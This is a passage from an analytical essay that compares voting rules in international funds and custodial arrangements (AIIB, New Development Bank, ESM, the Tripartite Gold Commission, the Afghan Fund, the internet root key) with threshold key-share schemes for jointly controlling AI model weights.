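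Jin Liqun, the AIIB's first president, told China Daily that new members were waiting to join and that China's "de facto veto power will be lost gradually", according to Pinsent Masons' *China rules out use of AIIB veto*. He also promised that the bank would not raise the threshold to preserve the veto.

The bank has since grown from 57 signatories to 106 members, but China's share of the votes has hardly changed because most newcomers bought few shares. Twenty-four members have only 50 shares each, so nearly all their votes come from the 12 percent of votes that is divided equally among members. When another country joins, most of its votes come out of the other members' portions of that 12 percent. A securities filing by AIIB (2019) shows that each of the 70 members then had 1,934 of these equal votes. With 106 members, each has about 1,300. That loss matters to a small state but not to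 China, which has almost 300,000 votes in all.

Larger newcomers could not end the veto either, because the treaty limits the capital to a million shares and fewer than 24,000 are left.

| Situation | China's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Signing of the treaty, June 2015 | 26.06 percent |
| June 2026 | About 26.1 percent |
| Other members buy every remaining share | About 25.5 percent |
| China loses its sole veto | 25 percent |

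Other members would have to buy about 45,000 more shares to bring China down to 25 percent. The governors would first have to raise the limit, which needs three-quarters of the votes and therefore China's consent. China would also have the right to buy its proportion of any new shares. Newcomers could dilute China's vote, as Jin said, but not enough to remove its veto unless China agrees. Founders of a shared AI model might similarly promise to reduce the largest holder's power by issuing more key shares to others later, but that holder could block the new shares if it had a veto over issuing them.

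China's veto also covers the choice of president. In June 2025 the governors elected Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice finance minister, to succeed Jin. The treaty requires only that the president come from the region, but nobody can win without China's votes. Scott Morris of the Center for Global Development told the journalist Chris Russell that this formalized China's power in a way no other multilateral development bank does.

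The directors, who run the bank between governors' meetings, also need three-quarters of all votes for major policies. AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) record that they reached this majority in December 2025 for changes to the financial risk policy. But China alone can't block an ordinary loan unless it is for a project in China, because every member can stop the bank from financing anything on its own territory.

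### Any four of five founders

China accepted a much weaker position in the New Development Bank, whose treaty the five governments signed in July 2014. Each founder took $10 billion of the first $50 billion in capital. The *Agreement on the New Development Bank* requires a simple majority of the votes cast for most decisions and two-thirds of all votes for some. The strictest rule, for admitting members and raising the capital, requires the support of four of the five founders as well as two-thirds of all votes.

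When each of the NDB's five founders had 20 percent of the votes, four founders had 80 percent and three had only 60, so the two stricter rules both required four founders, the equivalent of a 4-of-5 key-share quorum. Any two founders could block a decision, but one could not. Two could also block it by staying away, because the *Amended Rules of Procedures of Board of Governors* (2017) sets the attendance quorum at a majority of governors with two-thirds of the votes. If the founders voted by coin toss, at least four would approve a proposal about one time in five. If the AIIB's governors voted the same way, the requirement for two-thirds of them to approve would alone stop all but about one proposal in 3,000.

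The founders chose equal shares for several reasons. China's economy was larger than the other four combined, and India in particular did not want a bank that China could dominate. All five had also complained for years about weighted votes in the IMF and the World Bank, so copying them would have been awkward. Equal shares limited the size of the bank, because no founder could contribute more than South Africa, by far the smallest economy, could afford. The founders also shared out the offices, with the headquarters going to Shanghai, the first presidency to India, the first chairs of the two boards to Russia and Brazil, and the first regional office to South Africa.

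On the same day, the five signed a second treaty, for a $100 billion pool of currency reserves that they could draw on in a crisis. China pledged $41 billion, Brazil, India and Russia $18 billion each, and South Africa $5 billion. They decide on requests to draw on the pool by weighted vote, and China has almost 40 percent of the votes. Votes thus followed contributions in both treaties, so the bank, where the five contributed equally and have equal votes, is weak evidence that a large contributor will accept equality on principle.

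New members have changed the balance of votes very little. Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2021 and Egypt in 2023, with about $2.7 billion of shares in total, which reduced each founder's share of the votes from 20 percent to 19. Algeria followed in May 2025. Four founders can still reach two-thirds of the votes on their own, and will be able to until the newcomers hold more than $10 billion of shares. The treaty limits any one newcomer to 7 percent of the votes and guarantees the founders at least 55 percent together. If the founders' share fell that far, the newcomers could block a major decision, but their votes could never replace those of the four founders it requires. Lending to newcomers began only in December 2024, according to NDB's *Annual Report 2025*, more than three years after the first recipient, Bangladesh, had joined.

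### A founder under sanctions

In March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the New Development Bank put new transactions in Russia on hold. The AIIB did the same for Russia and Belarus. Neither bank suspended Russia's membership, so it kept its shares, votes and board seats in both. Suspension would have required one of each bank's highest majorities and, in the New Development Bank, a finding that Russia had failed to meet its obligations to the bank.

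Both banks presented the decision as financial prudence. They raise much of their money on international bond markets, and many investors would have avoided a bank that was still lending to Russia. Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who now heads the New Development Bank, said in 2023 that the bank was not considering new projects in Russia and was complying with the restrictions in those markets. Russia, a founder of the bank with 19 percent of its votes, lost access to new loans because of pressure from investors and foreign governments that had no votes.

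Russia did not retaliate by obstructing the bank. Russia was due to nominate the next president in 2025, but it proposed that Rousseff stay on because, Vladimir Putin said, it did not want to pass its own problems on to the bank. The governors re-elected her that March.

Russia cooperated, so the other four founders never had to use their power to act without it. They would have needed that power if, for example, Russia had refused to vote on admitting Egypt. Under a 5-of-5 rule, Russia could have blocked every new member this way. A 4-of-5 lock on model weights would likewise keep working if one holder became hostile or lost its key share, but not if two did.

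### Unanimity with an emergency exit

The ESM lends to eurozone governments that can no longer borrow at affordable rates. Its members have paid in about €81 billion and promised far more, which allows it to lend up to €500 billion. Members vote in proportion to their contributions. Bulgaria became the 21st member in June 2026 (ESM 2026). Before it joined, Germany had just under 27 percent of the votes, France 20, Italy just under 18 and Spain about 12.

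These weights do not normally matter for loans. The ESM's founding treaty requires "mutual agreement", which means a unanimous vote of the members taking part. A vote against by Malta blocks a loan just as one by Germany does, but an abstention does not.

The exception is for emergencies. The ESM's *Agreement Amending the Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026) keeps the founding treaty's test, which requires the European Commission and the European Central Bank both to conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the eurozone's economic and financial sustainability. If they do, 85 percent of the votes cast is enough. Two institutions without a vote therefore decide which threshold applies. The ESM must also set money aside in a separate reserve to cover the risk on any loan it approves this way.

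Germany, France and Italy each have more than 15 percent of the votes, so each can block a loan alone even in an emergency. At the IMF, the United States can block an 85 percent decision by abstaining, but in the ESM Germany has to vote no, because only votes cast are counted. If Germany abstained, the others could approve the loan with 85 percent of the remaining votes. Spain's share would then rise from 12 to 16 percent, so Spain could also block the loan alone.

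The emergency rule is also much easier to satisfy than the IMF's, although both require 85 percent, because the ESM has far fewer members and three of them hold almost two-thirds of the votes. If every member voted by coin toss, about one ESM loan in 20 would pass under the emergency rule, compared with fewer than one decision in 10,000 at the IMF. If all 21 ESM members had to agree, about one loan in two million would pass.

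The first version of the ESM treaty, signed in July 2011, had no emergency vote. That autumn, Slovakia's parliament rejected an enlargement of the ESM's predecessor, then approved it two days later after the government agreed to early elections. Finland refused to lend more to Greece without collateral. In December, the eurozone's leaders agreed to add an emergency procedure that required 85 percent of the votes. Finland, with less than 2 percent, resisted because it would lose its veto, but eventually accepted.

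In July 2012 Finland said it would oppose letting the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) buy government bonds on the market. Herman Van Rompuy, who chaired the meetings of EU leaders, replied that individual countries could not block decisions, according to investingLive's *Van Rompuy says individual states can't block ESM decisions* (2012). In an emergency, Finland could not block a decision alone, but Germany, France and Italy each could.

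The ESM has apparently never used its emergency voting procedure, and it approved its loans to Spain, Cyprus and Greece by mutual agreement. It probably came closest in the summer of 2015, when Finland was among the governments most reluctant to lend to Greece again and news reports discussed an emergency vote as a way to approve the loan without Finland's agreement. Finland eventually agreed, perhaps because it knew the others might outvote it, but its agreement alone doesn't show whether that affected its decision.

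### The Bundestag's part

German law requires the country's representative to vote against a new ESM loan unless the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, has approved it. An abstention would not protect parliament's control, because it would not block the loan under mutual agreement and might not block it in an emergency vote.

Germany's Constitutional Court allowed Germany to join the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) in 2012 on condition that the country's liability could not rise above €190 billion without its representative's consent. In 2014 the court added that Germany must always be able to pay its contributions on time. The ESM suspends the votes of members that fall behind on payments, and a suspension would also deprive the Bundestag of its say in ESM decisions.

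This kind of domestic approval can be quick. Eurozone finance ministers agreed on a third loan programme for Greece on 14 August 2015. Members of the Bundestag returned from their summer break and approved it on 19 August, by about 450 votes to 113. The ESM paid out €13 billion the next day, just in time for Greece to repay more than €3 billion to the European Central Bank. By then, the US Congress had delayed the IMF's 2010 reform for more than four years. The Bundestag had a deadline that would have been very damaging to miss, and the government had a large majority there.

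The ESM may have to make some decisions much faster in future. The amending agreement would let it lend to the EU fund that deals with failing banks, and sets a target of 12 hours for deciding on such a loan, or 24 in exceptional cases, "while respecting national constitutional requirements". A full parliament could hardly debate and vote in that time, so it would have to approve the terms in advance or leave the decision to a small committee. A state that promised to supply its key share within hours would first have to make the same choice.

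Every member has to ratify the reform, so a single member can block it. Italy's lower house voted it down in December 2023, after all the other members at the time had ratified it.

The European Commission had proposed a bigger change in 2017, which would have turned the ESM into an EU body called the European Monetary Fund. An 85 percent majority would have become the normal rule for loans. The EU's Council could also have objected to a decision and replaced it with its own by qualified majority. *European Monetary Fund* (2018), an article in the Austrian Law Journal, pointed out that even Germany and France would then have lost their vetoes. The member states did not adopt the proposal.

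### Who got the rule it wanted

| Fund | Largest contributor | Majority needed | Members that can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIB, major decisions | China, 30.5 percent of the capital | Two-thirds of governors with 75 percent of all votes | China |
| NDB, major decisions | Five founders equally | Four founders, and two-thirds of all votes | None |
| ESM, normal loan | Germany, about 27 percent | Every member that votes | All |
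| ESM, emergency loan | Germany, about 27 percent | 85 percent of votes cast | Germany, France and Italy |

China got a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), where it supplied the most money, despite its earlier offers to the Europeans. It accepted a fifth of the votes in the New Development Bank, but this was a small concession. Three months after signing that bank's treaty, China and 20 other Asian states signed the memorandum that led to the AIIB, where China could expect to lead.

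Germany kept a veto under both the ordinary and emergency voting rules of the ESM. It had to accept vetoes for France and Italy too, even though Italy seemed among the countries most likely to need a loan. The smaller members lost their vetoes only in emergencies, and only after Slovakia and Finland had shown how much trouble one small state could cause.

Some states joined the AIIB despite having very few votes. Forethought notes that Britain has about 3 percent and the Netherlands about 1 percent, and tentatively concludes that Western allies would accept weighted voting in an AI project. It adds that states might accept such voting only in lending institutions. This caveat matters because a small shareholder in the AIIB can lose no more than the price of its shares, whereas a state outvoted on the use of an AI model might lose far more.

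The founders seem to have chosen the thresholds with particular members in mind. China has 26 percent of the votes in the AIIB, where blocking takes just over 25 percent. Italy has almost 18 percent in the ESM, where blocking an emergency decision takes just over 15 percent. If the ESM had required an 80 percent majority in emergencies, Italy would not have had a veto, and if it had required 90 percent, Spain would also have had one.

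## Gold and bank reserves held under unanimous control

The eurozone's rescue fund has an emergency rule for when its members cannot all agree, but two smaller custodians had no such rule. From 1946 to 1998, the United States, Britain and France jointly held gold that Nazi Germany had looted from other countries, and could release it only if all three consented. Since 2022, a four-member board in Geneva has held $3.5 billion of Afghan central bank reserves on similar terms. The three Allies awarded most of the gold within three years, but kept much of Czechoslovakia's until 1982 and all of Albania's until 1996. The Geneva board has reported no payments except its own running costs.

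### Three governments and 336 tonnes of gold

At the end of the Second World War, Allied troops found a large part of Germany's gold in salt mines at Merkers. The Germans had melted down many of the looted bars, so nobody could tell which country they came from. The Allies agreed in Paris to pool the monetary gold they recovered and share it among the robbed countries in proportion to their losses. In September 1946 the United States, Britain and France set up the Tripartite Commission for the Restitution of Monetary Gold to judge the claims. Each government appointed one commissioner, and the commission's statute required them to decide unanimously (Michálek, 2017, *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*).

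This was equivalent to a 3-of-3 key-share quorum. A dealer could build one by splitting the key into three random numbers that add up to it, much as in the EU example, and giving one number to each government.

The pool eventually reached 336 tonnes, including 51.5 tonnes that Switzerland handed over in 1947. Ten countries filed claims, and the commission accepted claims for 514 tonnes. It could meet about 64 percent of those claims, according to the U.S. State Department's *Dissolution of the Tripartite Gold Commission* (1998).

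The commission made its first awards in October 1947, thirteen months after its founding, and gave 128 tonnes to Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Europe needed the money, so the commissioners didn't wait for the pool to be complete. They began with claims that had good records and no legal problems. By February 1949 they had awarded 208 tonnes, more than 60 percent of the eventual pool. The commission distributed only about 60 tonnes from 1958 onwards, according to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a US government report.

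Unanimity among three holders is not a very demanding rule. If each holder voted by coin toss, one proposal in eight would pass, about the same as under the EU's qualified majority. At first, these three also all wanted to get Western Europe's economies working again.

### Czechoslovakia's gold

Czechoslovakia claimed that Germany had taken about 45 tonnes of its gold. The commission awarded it 6 tonnes on 16 February 1948, days before the Communists took power in Prague. Czechoslovakia received its next payment 34 years later, in 1982.

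At first the commissioners asked for evidence, and some of their questions were reasonable. Half of the lost gold had been in London, in an account of the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based bank for central banks. In March 1939 the German occupiers made the Czechoslovak central bank order the transfer of this gold to Germany, and the Bank of England complied. Germany later paid for some of it in German currency, so the commissioners wanted to know whether it had been looted or sold. But in late 1951 they were still asking questions that Prague had answered in 1947 and 1948. When Czechoslovak experts asked whether they could expect the gold the following summer, the chairman replied that this was a matter for the three governments.

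Czechoslovakia appealed to those governments in November 1954. France agreed to hand over the gold. Britain, which wanted Prague to repay loans from 1939 and the war years, replied that the subject needed "special negotiations". The United States wanted compensation for American property that Czechoslovakia had nationalized after 1945, but its reply only referred Prague to a letter in which the commission had blamed unforeseen circumstances.

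Michálek relies mainly on Czechoslovak archives, which naturally record Prague's suspicions about American motives. The US Congress later confirmed those suspicions when it rejected a 1974 agreement that gave the American owners about $20 million. Congress considered this too little, ordered the executive to renegotiate, and barred release of the gold until it had approved a new agreement. The American commissioner's vote to release the gold therefore needed congressional approval, like the American vote on IMF quotas.

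In January 1982 Czechoslovakia agreed to pay $81.5 million and also settled with Britain, and the Allies released about 18.4 tonnes of gold. The price of gold had risen from $35 an ounce in 1948 to almost $400, so the released gold was worth more than $200 million. Czechoslovakia could therefore pay four times the 1974 figure and still gain substantially.

The American owners had a legitimate grievance, but it was unrelated to who owned the gold, and the Paris agreement did not make restitution conditional on paying other debts. Their claims could delay the gold's return only because the United States had a veto, so the unanimity rule caused most of this delay.

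A 2-of-3 rule would not have released the gold in 1954, however, because two of the three holders refused. It would have changed the bargaining afterwards. France was already willing, so Czechoslovakia could have settled with either Britain or the United States, whichever asked for less. The other would then have lost its leverage, and both would have known this when deciding how much to demand.

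### Albania's gold

In 1943 German troops took about 2.3 tonnes of the National Bank of Albania's gold from Rome. Italian investors had largely financed the bank, and both Albania and Italy claimed the gold. The commission provisionally awarded some gold to Albania in 1948, then withdrew the award because it did not consider itself competent to decide between the two claims.

Britain had a separate dispute with Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel, which damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors in 1946. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible and ordered it to pay Britain almost £844,000, but Albania refused. In 1951 the three governments agreed to ask an arbitrator whose gold it was. If it was Albania's, they would give it to Britain towards the unpaid judgment, unless Albania or Italy took the matter to the Court in time.

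The arbitrator found in Albania's favour in 1953. Italy then went to the Court, arguing that Albania owed it compensation for nationalizing the bank. The Court declined to decide, because it would have had to judge Albania's conduct without Albania's consent.

The gold stayed in the pool until after Communist rule in Albania ended. In 1992 Britain agreed to release Albania's proportional share, about 1.6 tonnes, and Albania agreed to pay Britain $2 million. The United States, which wanted compensation for nationalized property here too, settled for the same sum in 1995. According to the U.S. State Department's *Tripartite Gold Commission (TGC)* (1997), Albania received its payment on 29 October 1996, more than 48 years after the provisional award.

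The unanimity rule explains less of this delay than of Czechoslovakia's. Ownership of the gold was in real dispute until 1954, and any careful custodian would have waited. After that, a lower threshold would not have protected Albania, since all three governments had been prepared to give its gold to Britain. A 2-of-3 rule might have saved a few years at the end, because Britain and France could have released the gold once Britain had settled, while Albania was still negotiating with Washington.

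When the commission closed in September 1998, the three governments still held a small share for the former Yugoslavia. None of them objected to paying it out, but they were waiting for Yugoslavia's successor states to agree on how to divide it. A different voting rule among the three would not have sped up that agreement.

### Four trustees in Geneva

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion in the United States, most of it at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The United States froze the money and did not recognize the Taliban as the government. In 2022 it let half move to a new Swiss foundation, the Fund for the Afghan People. The Fund keeps its assets at the Bank for International Settlements, which has no role in approving payments.

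The Fund's board has four members: a US Treasury official, a Swiss diplomat and two Afghan economists. The economists are Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, a former governor of the central bank, and Shah Mehrabi, who still sits on its Supreme Council. The State Department had chosen both economists to give instructions about the frozen money.

SIGAR (2024), the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, examined the Fund's statutes for Congress. The board must make every decision unanimously, including making payments, appointing additional members and changing the statutes. It needs at least three members and has no maximum size. A fifth member would also have a veto, and Mehrabi told SIGAR that he wanted no more than five members, to avoid gridlock.

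The closest key-share quorum is 4-of-4, but under the statutes, as in the ESM, an abstention does not prevent unanimity. A trustee with a conflict of interest must abstain. SIGAR asked whether this would apply to Mehrabi if the board voted on returning money to the central bank, and the Treasury gave no clear answer. If one trustee is disqualified from a vote, the other three can still approve the payment. With a 4-of-4 quorum, they could not approve it without the disqualified trustee's key share, so a rule meant to keep that trustee out of the decision would block the payment.

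The board can also remove a member for cause, such as violating duties to the Fund, and that member cannot vote on the removal. The US government names its own representative, whereas the board reappoints the Afghan members every two years. Since board decisions must be unanimous, the American trustee can apparently block their reappointment.

### Four years without a payment

The Afghan Fund (2026) reported that it held $4.11 billion in assets at the end of 2025. In June 2026 its board approved a disbursement policy and a conflict-of-interest policy, the last two parts of its control system. The board announced no payment, although the Fund has committed to disclosing any it makes. SIGAR found that by September 2023 the Fund had spent a little of its interest on running costs and none on its intended purpose.

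There is no public record of a vote in which three trustees wanted to pay and the fourth refused. In June 2023 the board agreed in principle that it could use the money to pay Afghanistan's overdue debts to development banks, which would help keep aid flowing. Earlier that year, the debt to the World Bank was only about $5 million. The Swiss trustee supported the idea, but Mehrabi had told SIGAR that he thought paying such debts was the finance ministry's job.

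The Treasury said that no money would go out until the Fund had a system for keeping it from the Taliban and other people under sanctions. The condition is sensible for payments inside Afghanistan, but SIGAR could not see why a direct payment to a development bank needed it. The board also worked slowly on the system. After the ninth board meeting, in June 2025, the Afghan Fund (2025) announced that the next would probably take place that autumn, but it took place in June 2026.

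The United States will not support returning the reserves to the central bank until the bank shows that it is free of political influence, has adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and accepts an outside monitor. When SIGAR reported, the bank's top three officials were senior Taliban leaders under sanctions. SIGAR asked how the bank could ever show that it was free of political influence under those leaders and got no specific answer.

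Relatives of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 have claimed the Afghan reserves too, but their lawsuits do not explain the Fund's inaction. In February 2022 a federal court found that the relatives' orders did not cover the half that later went to Geneva. The lawsuits have since concerned the $3.5 billion still in New York. An appeals court rejected the claims by two votes to one in August 2025 (The Star's *September 11, embassy bombing victims cannot seize Afghan bank assets* (2025)) and refused to rehear the case in March 2026 (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026)). In October thirty state attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear it (Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims* (2026)).

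Neither half of the reserves has gone back to the central bank, even though only one half depends on four trustees. A dispute over who may act for Afghanistan underlies both cases. The US inspector general said in February 2025 that the Taliban had no legal right to the Fund's money, and the Taliban demanded its return to the central bank (WTOP's *The Taliban have no legal right to multibillion dollar Afghan fund* (2025)). The Taliban's economy minister was still asking for the reserves in November 2026 (Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (2026)).

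That dispute would probably have kept most of the money out of Kabul under any voting rule, but it does less to explain the delay in the small payments. The Taliban did not control the development banks, no court order blocked the payments, and the trustees agreed in principle that the Fund could pay the banks. The need to satisfy every trustee, and the Treasury in particular, probably did delay these payments.

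### One consent fewer

| Decision | Holders refusing | If the rule needed one consent fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak gold, 1954 | United States and Britain | Still blocked at 2-of-3 |
| Albanian gold, 1992 to 1995 | United States | Possible at 2-of-3, if France agreed |
| Yugoslav share, 1998 | None | No difference |
| Return of the Fund's reserves to the Afghan central bank | United States | Possible at 3-of-4, if the other three trustees agreed |

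If each holder decided by a coin toss, requiring approval from two of three holders instead of all three would raise the chance of release from one in eight to one in two. Requiring three of four instead of all four would raise it from one in sixteen to five in sixteen.

Under a 3-of-4 rule in Geneva, the Swiss and two Afghan board members could send $4 billion to a central bank run by the Taliban, over American objections. The American, the Swiss and Ahady could also spend the money in a way that Mehrabi opposed. The United States would have foreseen the first possibility and could easily have left all the reserves frozen in New York, so it almost certainly would not have let the money go to a board that could outvote it.

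The best argument for unanimity is that a government can put an asset under joint control without having to trust its partners' judgment, because they can do nothing with the asset unless that government agrees. The Allied arrangement lasted 52 years, most of them during the Cold War, and its running costs used only 0.4 percent of the gold. The Afghan Fund has grown by about 17 percent from investment income, and Switzerland has agreed to protect its assets (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council signs agreement on privileges and immunities* (2024)). Ahady conceded to SIGAR that the board had been less active than its members expected, but thought preserving the money was a large part of the job.

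*Do Afghan lives matter?* (Niland, 2026) argues that failed policies are hurting Afghan women and girls in particular, and that the Fund should finally recapitalize the central bank. In both cases, the holders could wait with little loss to themselves because the property belonged to somebody else. The same was true on the Iraq sanctions committee, where consensus let any member hold up a contract. States that had paid for an AI model would presumably want to use it, so a deadlock would hurt them as well.

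The two assets also held their value. Czechoslovakia's gold was worth about eleven times as much per ounce when it was returned, and the Afghan dollars earn interest. Model weights, however, can lose much of their value within a year or two as better models appear. A unanimous lock could therefore keep the weights safe until they had lost most of their value to their owners, unless the owners mainly wanted to make sure that nobody used them.

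## What changes when votes become key shares

When the IMF's directors vote to sell gold, the Fund's staff still have to sell it. The people who must carry out a vote can delay, misread or ignore it. For example, Belgium let interest flow out of Libya's frozen funds for years, and Russia and China do not accept that UN sanctions on Iran are back in force. In a key-share quorum, the holders who agree to open a file carry out that decision themselves by supplying the key shares that open it.

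When votes are key shares, officials can't ignore a decision to release the weights or release them without one. Mistakes also become harder to correct. If a delegate votes yes without authority, the government can disown the vote before anyone acts on it, but a key share handed over without authority works as well as any other. A government could guard against this by splitting its own key share again. The United States might give one half to the Treasury and the other to an officer of Congress, so that both would have to agree before the country's share could be used.

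### Why unanimity is so common

Nobody can force an outvoted government to comply, which may explain why so many organizations require unanimity. Maggi and Morelli (2003) start from this fact in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. They argue that founders who don't yet know which side they will be on should usually prefer a majority rule, since the winners' gains can outweigh the losers' losses, but that unanimity becomes attractive when the losers can refuse to comply. This is a reply to the economists Wicksell, Buchanan and Tullock, who argued that only unanimity guarantees that a decision leaves no member worse off.

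In the basic model, a joint action works only if every member takes part. For example, one member could undermine a common tariff by letting goods in cheaply. Suppose nine states face a series of such decisions. Success is worth 10 to each state, and taking part costs each state either 4 or 20, but only that state knows which. Low-cost states therefore gain 6 and high-cost states lose 10. If six states support an action, they gain 36 in total and the other three lose 30. If only five support it, they gain 30 and the other four lose 40. The best rule is therefore 6-of-9. In general, if the benefit is B, the low cost is L and the high cost is H, the best threshold is the fraction (H − B)/(H − L) of the members, rounded up to a whole state.

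Each of the three outvoted states can save 10 by staying out, which ruins the action for everyone. It will take part only if it would lose more than that from the end of cooperation. If each state is equally likely to be for or against every future decision, the 6-of-9 rule is worth about 0.37 per decision to each state. An outvoted state will therefore comply only if it values future cooperation at least as much as about 27 more decisions. Under unanimity, no state has to act against its own interest, so the rule can last among governments that care much less about the future. But it is worth only about 0.012 per decision, roughly a thirtieth as much.

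Raising the threshold to seven or eight would not help, because an outvoted state would still save 10 by staying out. In the model, the best choice is therefore either the best majority rule or unanimity, and nothing in between. The 75 and 85 percent majorities of the IMF and the newer funds fit this result badly, but those institutions hold the money themselves, so they can often act without the outvoted members' help. If compliance is no problem, an 85 percent majority is best only when each loser would lose between five and six times what each winner gains. Bargaining over who would get a veto more likely explains that figure.

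Some of the model's other predictions fit better. Maggi and Morelli expect unanimity for high-stakes questions and majority rule for technical ones, as in the EU. Like Posner and Sykes, they expect majority rule among members with similar interests, but their reason is that such members have more to lose if cooperation ends. They expect it among members that make decisions often for the same reason. They also suggest, in line with Caro-Burnett's model of the Security Council, that strong states may need vetoes even when weak ones don't.

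### What the lock can and can't enforce

Any six states can open a 6-of-9 lock without the other three. The outvoted states have no opportunity to defect, so Maggi and Morelli's reason for unanimity mostly does not apply to opening the lock. On this reasoning, states could accept a lower threshold for a lock than for a treaty that depends on everyone's cooperation.

Maggi and Morelli also consider actions that work without all the members. If nobody can enforce the vote, it is best for the supporters to go ahead alone once there are enough of them, much as they would with a key-share quorum. But Maggi and Morelli assume that a state that stays out is not harmed. A government that votes against releasing a powerful model is probably worried about what the others will do with it, and staying out won't protect it from that. It would still want a high threshold because being outvoted would harm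 it, which is the reason Posner and Sykes gave.

The larger problem is that key shares enforce the quorum for decrypting a model but not any limits on what happens to it afterwards. Suppose six states decrypt a model for one month to look for flaws in the software that runs power grids, and promise to delete it afterwards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard disk. Any state that handles the decrypted file could keep a copy, and the others might never know.

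Copying the weights changes the payoff from cheating in the voting model. A state that cheats on a tariff saves money once and loses its partners' future cooperation, but a state that keeps a copy of the weights can go on using them and needs its partners less. If the group planned only one release, there would be no later cooperation to lose, and the voting model would again lead to unanimity. Key shares therefore remove the need to trust outvoted members, but the group still has to trust whoever handles the weights after the release.

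It could avoid much of this problem by never letting the weights out. The internet's root key works this way. Computers find a website by looking up its name in a shared directory, and the root key is used to verify the keys that protect the top level of that directory. The operator, PTI, is an affiliate of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) keeps the working key inside sealed devices and allows it out only in encrypted form, for backup or for transfer to another PTI site. To activate a device, three of seven officers must insert their credentials one at a time. The officers, who come from separate organizations outside PTI, approve a use of the key without taking the key itself, and enough of them must stay present for as long as the device is active.

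The officers also have to keep meeting to renew their approval, because no signature made with the root key may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, PTI added an exception that lets the operator prepare signatures further in advance if a disaster might prevent a meeting. The operator withholds the extra signatures until they fall within the usual limit.

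A 3-of-7 rule would be risky for a file that anyone could copy, because two separate groups of three could each open it. The rule is safer here because both groups would have to use the same guarded machines. The operator of those machines could refuse them access, which gives it practical power like Belgium's over the money at Euroclear.

Founders of an AI project could similarly keep the weights in sealed machines that stop unless enough key holders renew their consent. Regular renewals would give each member a say in future decisions that they could lose, as majority rule requires in the voting model. The engineering would be much harder because a signing device does a small calculation a few times a year, while a popular AI model runs day and night on thousands of chips. The machines would also be only as secure as their encryption. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian,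 2026), AI companies have privately told the US government about weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use.

### Turning unequal votes into key shares

As in the IMF and Intelsat examples, the simplest way to copy a weighted vote is to give heavier members more key shares. If nine states hold 31, 20, 12, 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 3 percent of the votes, the founders can copy these weights exactly with 100 key shares. A 70 percent rule becomes a 70-of-100 lock, and only the largest state has a veto by itself, because the other eight hold just 69 shares.

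The founders might prefer fewer shares, for instance if each one were kept in its own guarded device. Suppose they issue ten and round each state's weight to the nearest 10 percent, with halves rounded up. The states get 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. At 7-of-10, the six states from the second largest to the seventh can open the lock with only 62 percent of the votes, so the largest state loses its veto. At 8-of-10 it gets the veto back, but the four largest states can't open the lock with 73 percent of the votes, because they hold only seven shares. With these ten shares, no threshold reproduces the original rule.

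*Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) shows how to round votes to shares more safely by accepting a range of vote totals where the result isn't guaranteed. For these nine states, its formula guarantees that at most 46 shares are needed to give every group with more than 70 percent of the votes more shares than any group with less than 60 percent. A share threshold can then separate the two kinds of group, but groups between 60 and 70 percent may fall on either side. Narrowing that range generally takes more shares.

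The method was designed for blockchains, where thousands of strangers hold very unequal sums. On one blockchain with almost 43,000 holders, 293 shares were enough to ensure that no group with less than a third of the money got half of the shares. Well over 42,000 holders must have received none. Those holders may not have minded, but a government that had joined a treaty would surely mind receiving no key share.

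Another method gives each holder a single share, which is longer for heavier holders. The dealer hides the key in a very large number, divides that number by a different prime for each holder, and gives the holder the remainder. A heavier holder gets a longer prime, so its remainder reveals more. Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan (2025), in *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing*, add a way for holders to check that the dealer has not cheated. This method also has a grey zone, and it limits how unequal the holders' weights can be. With one common choice of settings, if the largest holder has 10 percent of the weight, the smallest needs at least 0.085 percent. At the IMF, where the United States has 16.5 percent, the same ratio would exclude the dozens of members with less than about 0.14 percent. Shehata and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that very small holders pool their weight and act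 as one, as many IMF members already do when they share a director.

A small group of states doesn't need to round its voting weights to reduce the number of key shares. Even if the IMF issued one share for each of its roughly five million votes, the shares would take up only about 160 megabytes at 32 bytes each. Rounding the weights to save that much space would be careless if it removed a member's veto.

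### Seven rules for the same nine states

The table applies seven rules to the nine states, using their exact weights. The last column gives the chance of release if each state decided by coin toss.

| Rule | Smallest releasing coalition | Sole vetoes | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | 2 states | None | 49 percent |
| 70 percent of votes | 4 | The largest state | 20 percent |
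| 85 percent of votes | 6 | The two largest | 5 percent |
| Security Council style: the five largest are permanent, six yes votes needed | 6 | The five largest | 3 percent |
| EU style: 55 percent of states with 65 percent of votes, no four-state clause | 5 | None | 25 percent |
| Four of the five largest, with two-thirds of votes | 4 | None | 15 percent |
| Equal shares, 6-of-9 | 6 | None | 25 percent |

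The EU-style rule and the equal 6-of-9 rule have almost the same chance of release, but the largest state is much harder to bypass under the EU-style rule. Under 6-of-9, the six smallest states can unlock the weights, though they together hold only 37 percent of the votes. Under the EU-style rule, a group without the largest state needs 65 of the remaining 69 percentage points, so it can leave out the state with 4 percent or the one with 3 percent, but not both.

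A rule that gives no state a sole veto can still give one state nearly that much power. Under the sixth rule, the largest state can block a release with the help of any one other state, because together they have at least 34 percent. A large contributor that couldn't get a formal veto might well settle for that.

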